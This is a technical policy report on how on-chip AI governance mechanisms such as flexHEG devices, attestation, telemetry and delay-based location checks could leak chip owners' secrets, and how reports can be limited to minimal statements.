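# Ruling out covert surveillance channels in on-chip AI governance mechanisms

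## What governance hardware can see, and who might misuse it

Governance hardware consists of circuits, firmware or attached devices that report on how an AI chip is used or restrict that use. A report might state which country a chip is in, or that its owner has trained no model above an agreed size. Verifying even a short statement like this usually requires access to far more information than the statement contains, including the owner's secrets. Owners therefore want evidence that these secrets cannot leak out with the report through a covert channel, which is a way of passing information through something meant for another purpose.

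The owner (called the "prover" in much of the literature) is the firm or state that runs the chips. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a treaty partner, receives the reports and wants to know whether the owner followed a rule.

### Chips, weights and workloads

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The most valuable data on an accelerator is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and some knowledge of the model's structure can run the model without paying to train it.

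A workload is any job that runs on the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a workload as data going in, some processing, and different data coming out. In training, random weights and a dataset go in and better weights come out. In inference, when a finished model serves customers, the weights and a customer's request go in and an answer comes out. Large workloads spread across many chips that constantly swap partial results. For example, Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

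States already have rules that depend on what happens inside such clusters. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps) to train. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical check. A treaty would need more than self-reporting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which inspectors first locate most of the world's AI chips and then confirm that those chips run existing models and do no large-scale training.

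Export control is the nearest-term motive for governance hardware. The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them illegally. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, under which the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the act among three chip bills that Congress was considering for its annual defence bill.

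Firms have their own reasons to accept reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that accepting it might let a chipmaker keep foreign customers it would otherwise lose to wider export controls. A developer might also prefer having a machine confirm its compliance to having an inspector read its code.

### Inside a flexHEG device

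The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed open, updatable governance device for AI chips. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory, and a small auditable computer called the guarantee processor. In the most robust version, all data moving between the chip and the outside world passes through the guarantee processor, which can then observe, block, and encrypt the data and sign claims about it.

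Suppose a firm wants to show that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Petrie and Aarne sketch a procedure that runs roughly like this:

1. The firm turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor generates a fresh session number and sets its counter to zero.
2. While the chip works, the guarantee processor tallies operations. It can read the chip's own counters, scan the instructions, or estimate from power use.
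3. When one chip sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches its log, with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced that data. The receiving processor merges the logs and keeps the higher figure for each chip, so that it does not count the same work twice.
4. At the end, a guarantee processor adds up the log, compares the sum with the limit, and signs a statement with a private key that never leaves the enclosure. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key.

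For a cluster of a million chips, the log in step 3 would take up about 30 megabytes, while the statement in step 4 can be as short as "less than 10^26". The privacy argument for flexHEG is that only the statement, not the log, leaves the enclosure.

The enclosure has to protect both parties. If sensors detect a breach, it wipes the secret keys, and in some versions it also destroys the chip. This keeps an outsider from stealing the weights, and an owner who tries to falsify the count loses the ability to sign. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

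Nobody has built the full device. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, and Ansari says on-chip counting of operations still needs research, citing the lack of working prototypes.

### What a signed claim proves

Some of the technology for on-chip governance already exists and is called confidential computing. Some processors can run software inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's operator cannot read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity, software or state.

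*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how a processor can report which software it has loaded. As each layer of software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor then signs a report of the hashes with a key that a chain of certificates links to its vendor. Anyone who receives the report can compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected themselves.

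Attestation works well for establishing which software is running, but an owner worried about spying wants to know what else the software and the chip might be doing. *Double Blind Evals* points out that an enclave running code nobody outside has read could copy out all of a user's data and still produce a valid attestation. Attestation therefore helps an owner only when the software is open to inspection, and only to the extent that the hardware can be trusted.

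The second condition is harder to meet. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes trusted execution environments as fast but dependent on trust in the vendor and in the enclave's implementation. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid attestations for a process of their own. It adds that they could add a fake enclave to a network, but that alone would not let them decrypt one that is already running. Accidental flaws are also a risk. The ÆPIC Leak, for example, let an attacker using only software extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations.

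### What each data source gives away

How much data a guarantee processor could steal depends on where it connects. The middle column below follows Petrie and Aarne's list of possible data sources, and the right-hand column lists what a dishonest device could collect from each.

| Data source | What it offers a verifier | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | The model's structure; snapshots for later audit | Weights, training data, customers' requests and answers |
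| Instructions sent to the chip | The kind of computation under way | Training methods and efficiency tricks |
| Traffic between chips | How many chips cooperate, and on what | Partial weights and results, if the device reads them before encryption |
| Performance counters | Operation counts, memory access patterns, link use | The scale, timing and probable type of work |
| Power use | A cross-check that is hard to fake without physical changes | Activity patterns; with fine enough measurement, possibly cryptographic keys |

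Memory is by far the most sensitive source, and some fairly ordinary components can read it. Nvidia lets third-party devices read chip memory directly, and so can the network card, which is where Petrie and Aarne would prefer to retrofit a guarantee processor. They put the link from an H100 to the wider network at about 128 gigabytes per second. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 takes up 810 gigabytes, so the whole model could cross such a link in under seven seconds. A malicious device in that position could easily read the weights but would have difficulty getting them out of the building.

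Counters and power readings pose little risk to the weights themselves, but they reveal a lot about what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers working from power, network and chip-utilisation data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work. But an owner who doesn't suspect surveillance won't be disguising anything, so the cooperative figure is arguably the relevant one for covert surveillance. Knowing when a laboratory began a very large training run would be valuable to a rival, even without the weights.

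Much of this exposure predates governance hardware. The H100 already counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic, and firmware can read those counters. Nvidia's chips also contain a management processor with "full access to everything in the GPU", according to a description that Petrie and Aarne quote. Owners who object to a guarantee processor therefore already rely on a closed component with the same access. A guarantee processor adds an ongoing reason to send information out and a recipient the owner doesn't control.

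### Who could misuse the access

The size of a secret affects whether a spy can realistically steal it. Leaking Llama 3's weights through a covert channel that carries one bit per second would take about 205,000 years, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes. The key is useful only to someone who can also obtain the encrypted data, but a state that taps network cables may well have it. Training recipes, customer records and simple facts, such as whether a military is using a particular cluster this week, fall between these extremes.

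Several parties are in a position to build or exploit such a channel:

- The chip designer decides what circuits exist and could add one that nobody documents. It has a commercial motive for curiosity, too. O'Gara and colleagues note that chipmakers may want to know how customers use their products in order to enforce terms of service and keep cheaper chips out of data centres.
- The foundry, the factory that makes the chip, could insert a hardware Trojan, meaning a malicious change during design or manufacture. As chips grow larger and more complex, such changes become harder to find.
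- The firmware signer holds the key that authorises new code. Chips with Secure Boot run only firmware that carries the right signature, so whoever controls the key also controls what a guarantee processor will do next month.
- The verifier receives reports legitimately and might try to read more out of them than the owner agreed to. Even an honest verifier can be a weak point, because a government agency that collects data on many firms' chips becomes a target for thieves.
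- A government could compel any of these parties to help it, probably in secret.

The Clipper chip is a well-known precedent for the last possibility. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls, with a built-in way for agencies to listen once they had established their authority. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sells in China. The regulator cited a US proposal to put tracking and positioning functions in exported chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025). It demanded an explanation and supporting documents about "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cited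 the Clipper chip as a reason never to build them. The denial may well be true, but it gives a Chinese buyer no way to check, and it comes from the chip's designer, which is under US jurisdiction.

Petrie and Aarne observe that someone who wants to escape a limit on computing may have to defeat thousands or millions of devices, while someone who wants to steal data may need to defeat only one. Random inspections that would reliably catch mass tampering could therefore easily miss a single altered chip in the right server.

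### Two fears that feed each other

The owner fears that the device will be used to spy, and the verifier fears that the owner will fool its monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has traditionally protected users from outsiders, whereas monitoring treats the user as a possible attacker. The device must therefore contain parts that its owner cannot open or change. Because these parts sit next to the model weights, they give an owner who already fears spying another reason for suspicion.

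Most measures that reassure the verifier also increase the owner's risk of being spied on. Counters reveal little, but an owner who controls the firmware can easily falsify them, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer the guarantee processor to read memory and recompute random samples of the chip's work. An owner could also hide part of the total compute by passing off results from an earlier training run as fresh training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose hashing the data that enters the cluster and having an auditor inspect samples of it, which exposes a trade secret to another party. Encryption between guarantee processors stops the owner from forging messages, but an owner without the keys also can't read what the devices send each other.

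Automated checks that classify workloads are harder to fool when a chip's owner does not know how they work, but then the owner cannot tell what they collect. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some agreements depend on openness and could not use secret checks.

Refusing access also carries risks. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states that do not trust chip monitoring may fall back on full visibility of every workload, or on switching the chips off while a rival's inspectors watch. An owner who blocks a modest device for fear of spying may then face much more intrusive demands. On the other hand, O'Gara and colleagues warn that fear of leaks could push developers to race ahead before competitors learn their methods.

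The conflict is only partial. Both sides benefit from an open design that their experts can study, and checking data locally means less of it has to be sent out. But local checking concentrates access in one component that both sides must trust. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid relying on such a component by working at the data centre's outer wires instead of inside the chip.

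### What the owner needs to be able to trust

David Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept, gives the clearest statement of the owner's side in *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025). *flexHEG* uses the standard division of information security into confidentiality (nobody else can read your data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (nobody can stop you from computing) to set out what each party should be able to trust the device to do. The governing authority should be able to rely on the device to block forbidden computations whatever the owner does, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. The owner should be able to rely on it never to help anyone violate confidentiality or integrity, and to restrict availability only under openly disclosed policies.

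The surveillance requirement is that no authority can use the device to watch the system covertly, regardless of any future firmware update. It still allows reports that the owner knows about. The condition on updates is much more demanding, because inspecting today's firmware cannot rule out covert surveillance after an update.

Dalrymple adds that the device's core functions must work with no outgoing connection, or behind a data diode, a link that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. The device could still receive new rules from outside, and it could check its location using one-way satellite signals.

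Petrie and Aarne turn similar concerns into engineering goals. Of their 25 design goals for flexHEG, item 11 is the absence of backdoors for secret surveillance or control, and item 12 is the absence of intentional security flaws. Item 13 requires that third parties can verify that the system operates as expected. A device that met items 11 and 12 but not item 13 could be useless to a suspicious owner, who would have no way to know that it met them. Petrie and Aarne expect that states may take part in designing the hardware and could plant subtle weaknesses, such as unwanted electrical coupling between components. They concede that it may be very difficult to protect against these with confidence.

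Petrie and colleagues also retreat from part of the original vision, in which the device would enforce rules on its own and send nothing back. They doubt that chips can check every relevant rule locally, partly because malicious intent is not visible in a computation, and they doubt that early devices could reliably limit their own future updates. Their version therefore lets owners send at least minimal reports. This concession is sensible, but it brings back the problem that a data diode would have solved, because a device that reports needs an outbound channel.

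Any assurance to the owner then has to be one of three quite different claims.

A finding that no leak was observed covers only the period of observation. An engineer might record all of a device's traffic for a month and find nothing odd. That is real evidence, but only about the connections the engineer watched and the hiding methods the engineer thought to look for. A function still waiting for its trigger would pass the test.

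A claim that no leak is possible through a particular path is a claim about physics or mathematics. If a correctly built data diode is the only thing on a cable, no data can leave through that cable, however malicious the firmware. Data could still leak through the power line, through radio emissions, or with a technician who carries a failed board out of the building. Dalrymple's design addresses some of these risks with an enclosure that emits masking noise.

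Nvidia has claimed that its chips contain no hidden functions. This is a claim about the whole device, so proving it would require examining the complete design, showing that the manufactured chip matches it, and repeating part of the work for every firmware update. Even then, the device might leak information by accident. A cryptographic circuit with no hidden function can still reveal its key through variations in power use, which engineers call a side channel.

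Neither a clean traffic record nor a proof about the current firmware meets Dalrymple's requirement, because the record covers only firmware that has already run and the proof no longer applies after the next update. The remaining options are limits that firmware cannot change, either physical control over every path out of the facility or restrictions fixed in circuits that someone has checked.

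## Deciding what a chip may report

The parties have to agree on what a governance device may send before anyone can restrict what leaves it. Data minimisation, the privacy engineering principle of collecting and passing on only what the purpose requires, suggests a rough procedure for AI chips. The parties write down the rule they want to check, then look for the smallest statement that would settle whether the chip's owner followed the rule. The device works out that statement locally and sends nothing else.

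A report that can take one of k values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, not counting anything hidden in its timing or signature. A yes or no therefore carries at most one bit, which is enough to report whether a model met a rule such as "this model took no more than 10^26 operations to train". An exact count reveals more. Petrie and Aarne set aside 12 bytes, or 96 bits, for each chip's count, and a rival who learned a laboratory's exact total could estimate its budget and efficiency.

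Sometimes a less revealing fact is enough. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners might not have to describe their workloads at all if they can show that their chips sit in small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exclude most smaller owners.

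### From receipts to a single sentence

Petrie and colleagues use the word "receipt" for a signed record of what data a chip processed and how. Suppose that devices A, B and C issue receipts for 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25 operations towards the same model. A guarantee processor adds the figures into a new receipt for 6 × 10^25, then reduces that to "less than 10^26". The owner decides whether to show it to anyone, unless a law or treaty requires disclosure.

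The reduction has to come last, because the system needs a separate log entry for each chip for as long as the work continues. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only running totals, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

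Petrie and Aarne suggest that data leaving the cluster could carry a certificate with the detailed log, in case somebody combines it with other work later. This makes counting easier but exposes the owner's information, because the log shows how many chips took part and how much each one did, and contains hashes of data from outside the cluster. Anyone who already has a copy of a suspected dataset can hash it and look for a match, although the hash alone doesn't reveal the dataset. Encrypting the log so that only other guarantee processors can read it would be safer. If the owner keeps only the short statements, precision is lost when work is combined, because a model merged from two that each took "less than 10^26" operations can be certified only as having taken "less than 2 × 10^26".

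All of this concerns a single model. A treaty would more likely need a negative claim, such as "this owner has trained no model above the limit", which requires evidence covering every job the owner ran. Petrie and colleagues call this method compute accounting, a term they take from Baker and colleagues. The owner's receipts must show that no job contributed to a forbidden training run, and the recorded operations and idle time must together account for the data centre's full capacity. The guarantee processor therefore also has to confirm when chips were switched off. A firm that runs only physical simulations could combine a month of receipts into a statement that its chips did no AI work that month.

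The final statement can still be one bit, but to produce it, the devices have to observe everything the owner does, including work unrelated to the rule. Compute accounting therefore benefits most from local processing, and would also do the most damage if the devices did not work as claimed.

### What twenty honest answers reveal

A device with no hidden function can still reveal a secret through a series of true answers. Suppose a training run took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A verifier knows that the total is between zero and 10^26, and may ask whether it is below any threshold the verifier chooses.

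| Question | Answer | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 × 10^25? | Yes | 0 to 5 × 10^25 |
| Below 2.5 × 10^25? | No | 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 |
| Below 3.75 × 10^25? | No | 3.75 to 5 × 10^25 |
| Below 4.375 × 10^25? | Yes | 3.75 to 4.375 × 10^25 |

Each answer halves the range, so after n answers its width is 10^26 / 2^n. Twenty answers narrow the total to a range of about 9.5 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the original. At the peak speed that Petrie and Aarne quote for an Nvidia H100, one chip performs that many operations in about 13 hours. The verifier would know the size of a run that kept thousands of chips busy for weeks to within that much work by one chip.

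Even if the threshold stays fixed, a verifier who asks every day whether a running count has passed 10^25 will learn which day it did, which shows how fast the owner is working. The verifier can also work out one cluster's total by subtracting the total for all the other clusters from the total for all the owner's chips.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes software that proves mathematically that a particular language model produced a particular answer. Each proof discloses some values computed from the model's internal numbers. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would together reveal the weights of a closed model, and so recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public. A proof for a model with 32 billion weights takes 92.5 seconds, so one GPU running continuously could produce 20,000 of them in about three weeks.

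The simplest remedy is to fix the thresholds in advance. If an agreement allows questions only about 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, the answers can only place a finished run in one of four bands, so they carry at most two bits however often the verifier asks. The verifier must not be able to change the thresholds on its own, because each new threshold would let it ask another question.

Where the parties can't foresee the thresholds, they can cap the number of questions. With q yes-or-no answers a verifier can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities, so five answers can divide a range into at most 32 bands. The cap has to cover everyone who might share answers, or two agencies with ten questions each could pool their results to get twenty answers. The device also needs a counter that survives restarts and firmware updates. The mathematics of FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, imposes a cap.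 According to Solberg, the fingerprint it uses to hide a model's weights can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

Running counts reveal less when they are reported over long periods. One yes or no per quarter, issued after the quarter has ended, reveals at most 12 bits in three years, while a daily answer could reveal 1,095. Aggregating over many chips hides what each cluster is doing, but only if the groups stay fixed, since otherwise the verifier can subtract one total from another. The drawback of aggregation is that the verifier may learn that somebody broke a limit without learning where.

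A device can add noise, a random error, to a figure before reporting it, but this is suitable only where the rule tolerates mistakes. Noise would do little harm to a statistic about how much computing an industry used, but with a hard limit it could lead to a false accusation against an owner at 99% of the allowance. The device also has to draw the error once and reuse it. If every answer contains fresh noise, a verifier can average 100 answers and cut the error tenfold. The owner also needs to trust the source of the random numbers, because a device that chooses its own can hide data in them.

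These limits would frustrate an honest investigator, who may have a good reason to ask about one cluster on a particular day. An agreement could allow extra questions with the owner's consent. The owner would then at least know about each question and could keep track of what the answers reveal together.

### What power and activity readings reveal

Some proposals would have chips report raw measurements of their activity, on the grounds that these contain no weights or data. The best evidence on what such measurements reveal comes from researchers who want to detect hidden training.

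Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine counters that are always available on recent Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They read each counter once per second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models. A standard classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and did almost as well with five seconds of data. When they trained the classifier on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. A spy could therefore probably develop a classifier on its own chips and use it on somebody else's.

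Rahman and Tajdari describe this telemetry as privacy-preserving because it never accesses weights, training data or the settings of a training run. That description is fair for those items, but the telemetry can still reveal that a large training run has started, which an owner may want to keep secret. Nine readings per second also produce 777,600 numbers per chip per day, far more than is needed to tell whether the chip was training.

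An outside sensor can identify workloads about as well as the chip's built-in counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, at ten million samples per second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training stands out mainly because updating the weights draws power in a distinctive way. Performance fell only slightly when they kept one sample in 256, which is close to the sampling rate of ordinary audio equipment.

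Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip that repeated one job in a loop, and a cluster running many different jobs might be harder to read. But they cite attacks that recovered much more than the type of workload. Some used physical side channels, in several cases electromagnetic emissions, to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Others reconstructed users' text from the way a model routes words among its specialised parts, or "experts". So an owner can't assume that finer measurements will reveal only the type of workload.

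Switching off a chip's built-in counters would not be enough to hide how the chip is used. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that delays in computation and memory access show patterns of use even without trusted firmware or the vendor's counters.

To minimise the data released, a designer can run the classifier next to the sensor and release only its conclusion, at fixed times and from a fixed list. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a method that could work this way. It reduces each five-second window of a chip's current to 25 features and compares them with recordings from a replica of the work that the chip's owner declared. Such a monitor would need to report only a match or a mismatch. Somebody would still have to run the replica, and the owner would want to do that on its own premises.

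### Checking records without handing them over

Many rules require examining detailed records. The three main ways to do this without giving the records to the verifier are to check them on the device, have the owner prove facts about them mathematically, or examine them in a building that both sides guard.

The flexHEG approach does the checking on the device. Petrie and Aarne describe three automatic methods, in addition to logging everything for a human auditor. The guarantee processor can scan ordinary workloads for telltale patterns. It can require the owner to declare each operation and then recompute a random sample of the results. Or the chip can accept jobs only through a software framework that makes forbidden jobs impossible to write.

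Petrie and Aarne favour declared operations for long-term research. By their estimates, if each chip produces 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, a million chips produce 10 gigabytes per second, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. Collecting all the records in one place would therefore be impractical as well as dangerous, so they have to be condensed early. A remaining drawback is that the approach needs a processor that both sides trust.

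#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Researchers have even proposed physical versions for inspecting nuclear warheads. For AI workloads, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the model's weights or data. This is a short fingerprint that fixes the contents without showing them.
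2. The owner's software rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations.
3. The software produces a proof that the owner knows values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment.
4. The verifier checks the proof, usually in milliseconds or seconds, without seeing the values.

This suits an owner who fears spying, because the owner can produce the proof on its own machines with software it has inspected, and no one else's hardware needs access to the weights. But producing proofs takes a lot of computation, because the software has to account for every intermediate value using arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for. One fine-tuning step for a model with seven billion weights goes through about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. Checking can also be slow. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a faster way to verify a model's answers, reports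 that a FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds to check.

The systems below ran on different GPUs and prove different things, so the times indicate only the general scale.

| System | What it proves | Time to prove on one GPU | Hides the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens (word fragments), 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | Yes | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
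| VeriLoRA | One step of a cheap form of fine-tuning, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds | Yes | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's performance on 512 tokens, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Yes | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | One new token after a 1,024-token prompt, 400 billion weights | 58.8 seconds | Yes | *Maverick* |

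Proving answers from large models is becoming practical. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves, and FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights. Proving training is much further from practical. The VeriLoRA proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step. If the same factor held for full training, proving every step of a 100-day run would occupy the same cluster for about 270 years.

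The system in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving how well the finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of training. The paper's proving time is a sum of benchmarks for separate operations, and a complete audit may take longer. But good performance on those inputs doesn't show how many operations the training took, so the proof can't show whether training stayed within a compute limit.

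For a compute limit, the owner could prove a much smaller claim, that a set of signed receipts adds up to less than the threshold. The log would stay with the owner, and the proof would cover some additions and signature checks instead of the training itself. The verifier would still depend on the guarantee processors to count correctly. No proof about declared work can rule out undeclared work, so a claim that something didn't happen also needs compute accounting. Proofs are also large. FlashProve's are about 18.8 megabytes each, which leaves far more room for hidden data than a yes or no does if the owner uses proving software that somebody else wrote.

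#### A building that both sides guard

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) proposes a secure neutral data centre that the owner and the verifier oversee jointly. The owner's hardware produces only commitments while it works. The owner later brings the underlying data to the neutral site, where the commitments show whether it is the original. The verifier's tests run there, and only the results leave. The tests can also stay secret, which helps when they contain dangerous knowledge or when an owner could prepare for them.

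The devices at the owner's site can be much simpler under this arrangement, because they record fingerprints and don't have to interpret anything. But the weights and training data are held in a building that a rival helps to guard, and a single breach there could expose all of them. Baker and colleagues also propose small computing clusters that both sides physically secure, but say that how to build them is still an unsolved problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

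Parts of the idea already work between parties that more or less trust each other. Harack reports that in one demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Such schemes rely on confidential computing. Harack considers this probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against betting that it would protect state secrets from a determined attack by the United States or China.

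### Rules that need a human reader

Petrie and colleagues' doubts about checking every rule on the chip apply to any automatic method. A device can reduce receipts to a short statement only if somebody can define that statement exactly. "Less than 10^26 operations" is easy to define, but "this model is safe" may not be. Their other example is a search for flaws in a computer system, which can involve the same computation whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. For rules like these, somebody acting for the verifier may have to read the detailed receipts.

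They propose two safeguards. The inspector reads the records in a controlled room and can take away only what they remember, and the owner watches to make sure they don't look for anything unnecessary. This should work well for weights, since nobody can memorise 810 gigabytes. It works much less well for training methods, because an expert could easily remember an unusual mix of training data or a trick that halves the cost of a run, and those may be the secrets a competitor wants most. Harack similarly points out that people can inspect a program byte by byte to confirm that it keeps nothing, but can't do this with a human inspector.

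Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might eventually replace the inspector, because the owner could make sure it passed on only its conclusion. If both sides erased the agent after each inspection, it would keep no memory of what it saw. But reading its weights byte by byte wouldn't show what it had learned to look for or how it might phrase its findings. Like the chip, the agent would therefore need a fixed list of possible answers and a cap on how many it can give.

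Petrie and Aarne also consider restricting when people can see the records. The logs could stay on the owner's premises, like an aircraft's black box, and investigators would open them only after an incident. Or regulators could receive them after an agreed delay, when the methods they describe are no longer new. A six-month delay might protect a training technique that competitors will soon discover anyway, but regulators would receive the logs too late to stop a forbidden training run that lasts three months.

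## Location checks and the dispute over tracking chips

Governments will probably require AI chips to report their location before anything else. An export regulator mainly wants to know whether a chip is still in a permitted area, which takes one bit per check, but the usual methods disclose more.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares three methods. A chip can work out its own position from satellites such as GPS, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. It can detect nearby phone masts and wifi routers, which locates it to within 50 to 500 metres in cities. Or a server can time how long the chip takes to answer a message, which locates it to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. IAPS prefers the last method, although it is the least precise, because it is the hardest to fake. About $200 of equipment can fool a GPS receiver,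 but nothing can make a signal travel faster than light. GPS signals also can't get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out.

### Timing a signed reply

A delay-based check needs a landmark server, which is a computer at a place the verifier knows, and a private key inside the chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a firmware update that would give each chip a unique key and the software to answer a landmark. The exchange then works like this:

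1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. Because the number is fresh, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. It converts the time into a maximum distance. It may repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time, since congestion can only add delay.
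5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles.

Light in a glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. A signal that makes the round trip in 10 milliseconds has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and the routers and the signing itself take time. A cautious verifier would use the vacuum speed instead, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres, in case the owner sends the signal by radio for part of the route.

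A chip can't reply to a challenge before the challenge arrives, so a fast reply proves that the chip, or at least its key, is near the landmark. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the chip can delay its reply. To show that a chip is not in China, a verifier therefore has to show that it is near somewhere else. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore would rule out Hainan and the whole Chinese mainland.

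The method works much less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip in China. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) puts the extra delay at the edges of the internet at about 5 milliseconds, so a chip with an ordinary connection would fail the test even if it were in the building next door. The landmark would have to be in the data centre or have a very direct link to it.

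*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used public measurement servers as landmarks to test the true site of a cloud GPU and 11 false ones around the world. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones, but an owner could have falsely claimed either of the other two. One of the 169 landmarks that responded reported an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong, so a verifier has to check the landmarks as well as the chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

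Owners can cheat in several ways. Avellar and Grunewald mention private "dark fibre" links, which avoid public internet congestion and so make a distant chip seem closer. This fools a verifier who assumes typical internet delays to get a tighter estimate, but not one who relies only on the speed of light and accepts a larger circle of possible locations. An owner could also take control of a landmark, or extract a chip's key and use it to answer from a permitted country. Petrie and colleagues therefore argue that flexHEG-style physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

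For an owner who fears spying, the method's best feature is that it needs little access. The signing component needs a key and a network connection, but does not need model weights or customer data. Avellar and Grunewald recommend giving it only a limited interface to the rest of the chip. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

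### What else a reply discloses

Even a bare exchange reveals more than a distance.

| What the reply discloses | Why | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's identity | The landmark needs to know whose public key to use | A group signature, which shows only that some registered chip answered, though the verifier then can't count chips |
| A network address | The landmark has to send the challenge somewhere | A relay, though it adds delay and so enlarges the circle |
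| When the chip is on | A chip answers only when it has power and a connection | Infrequent checks at fixed times |
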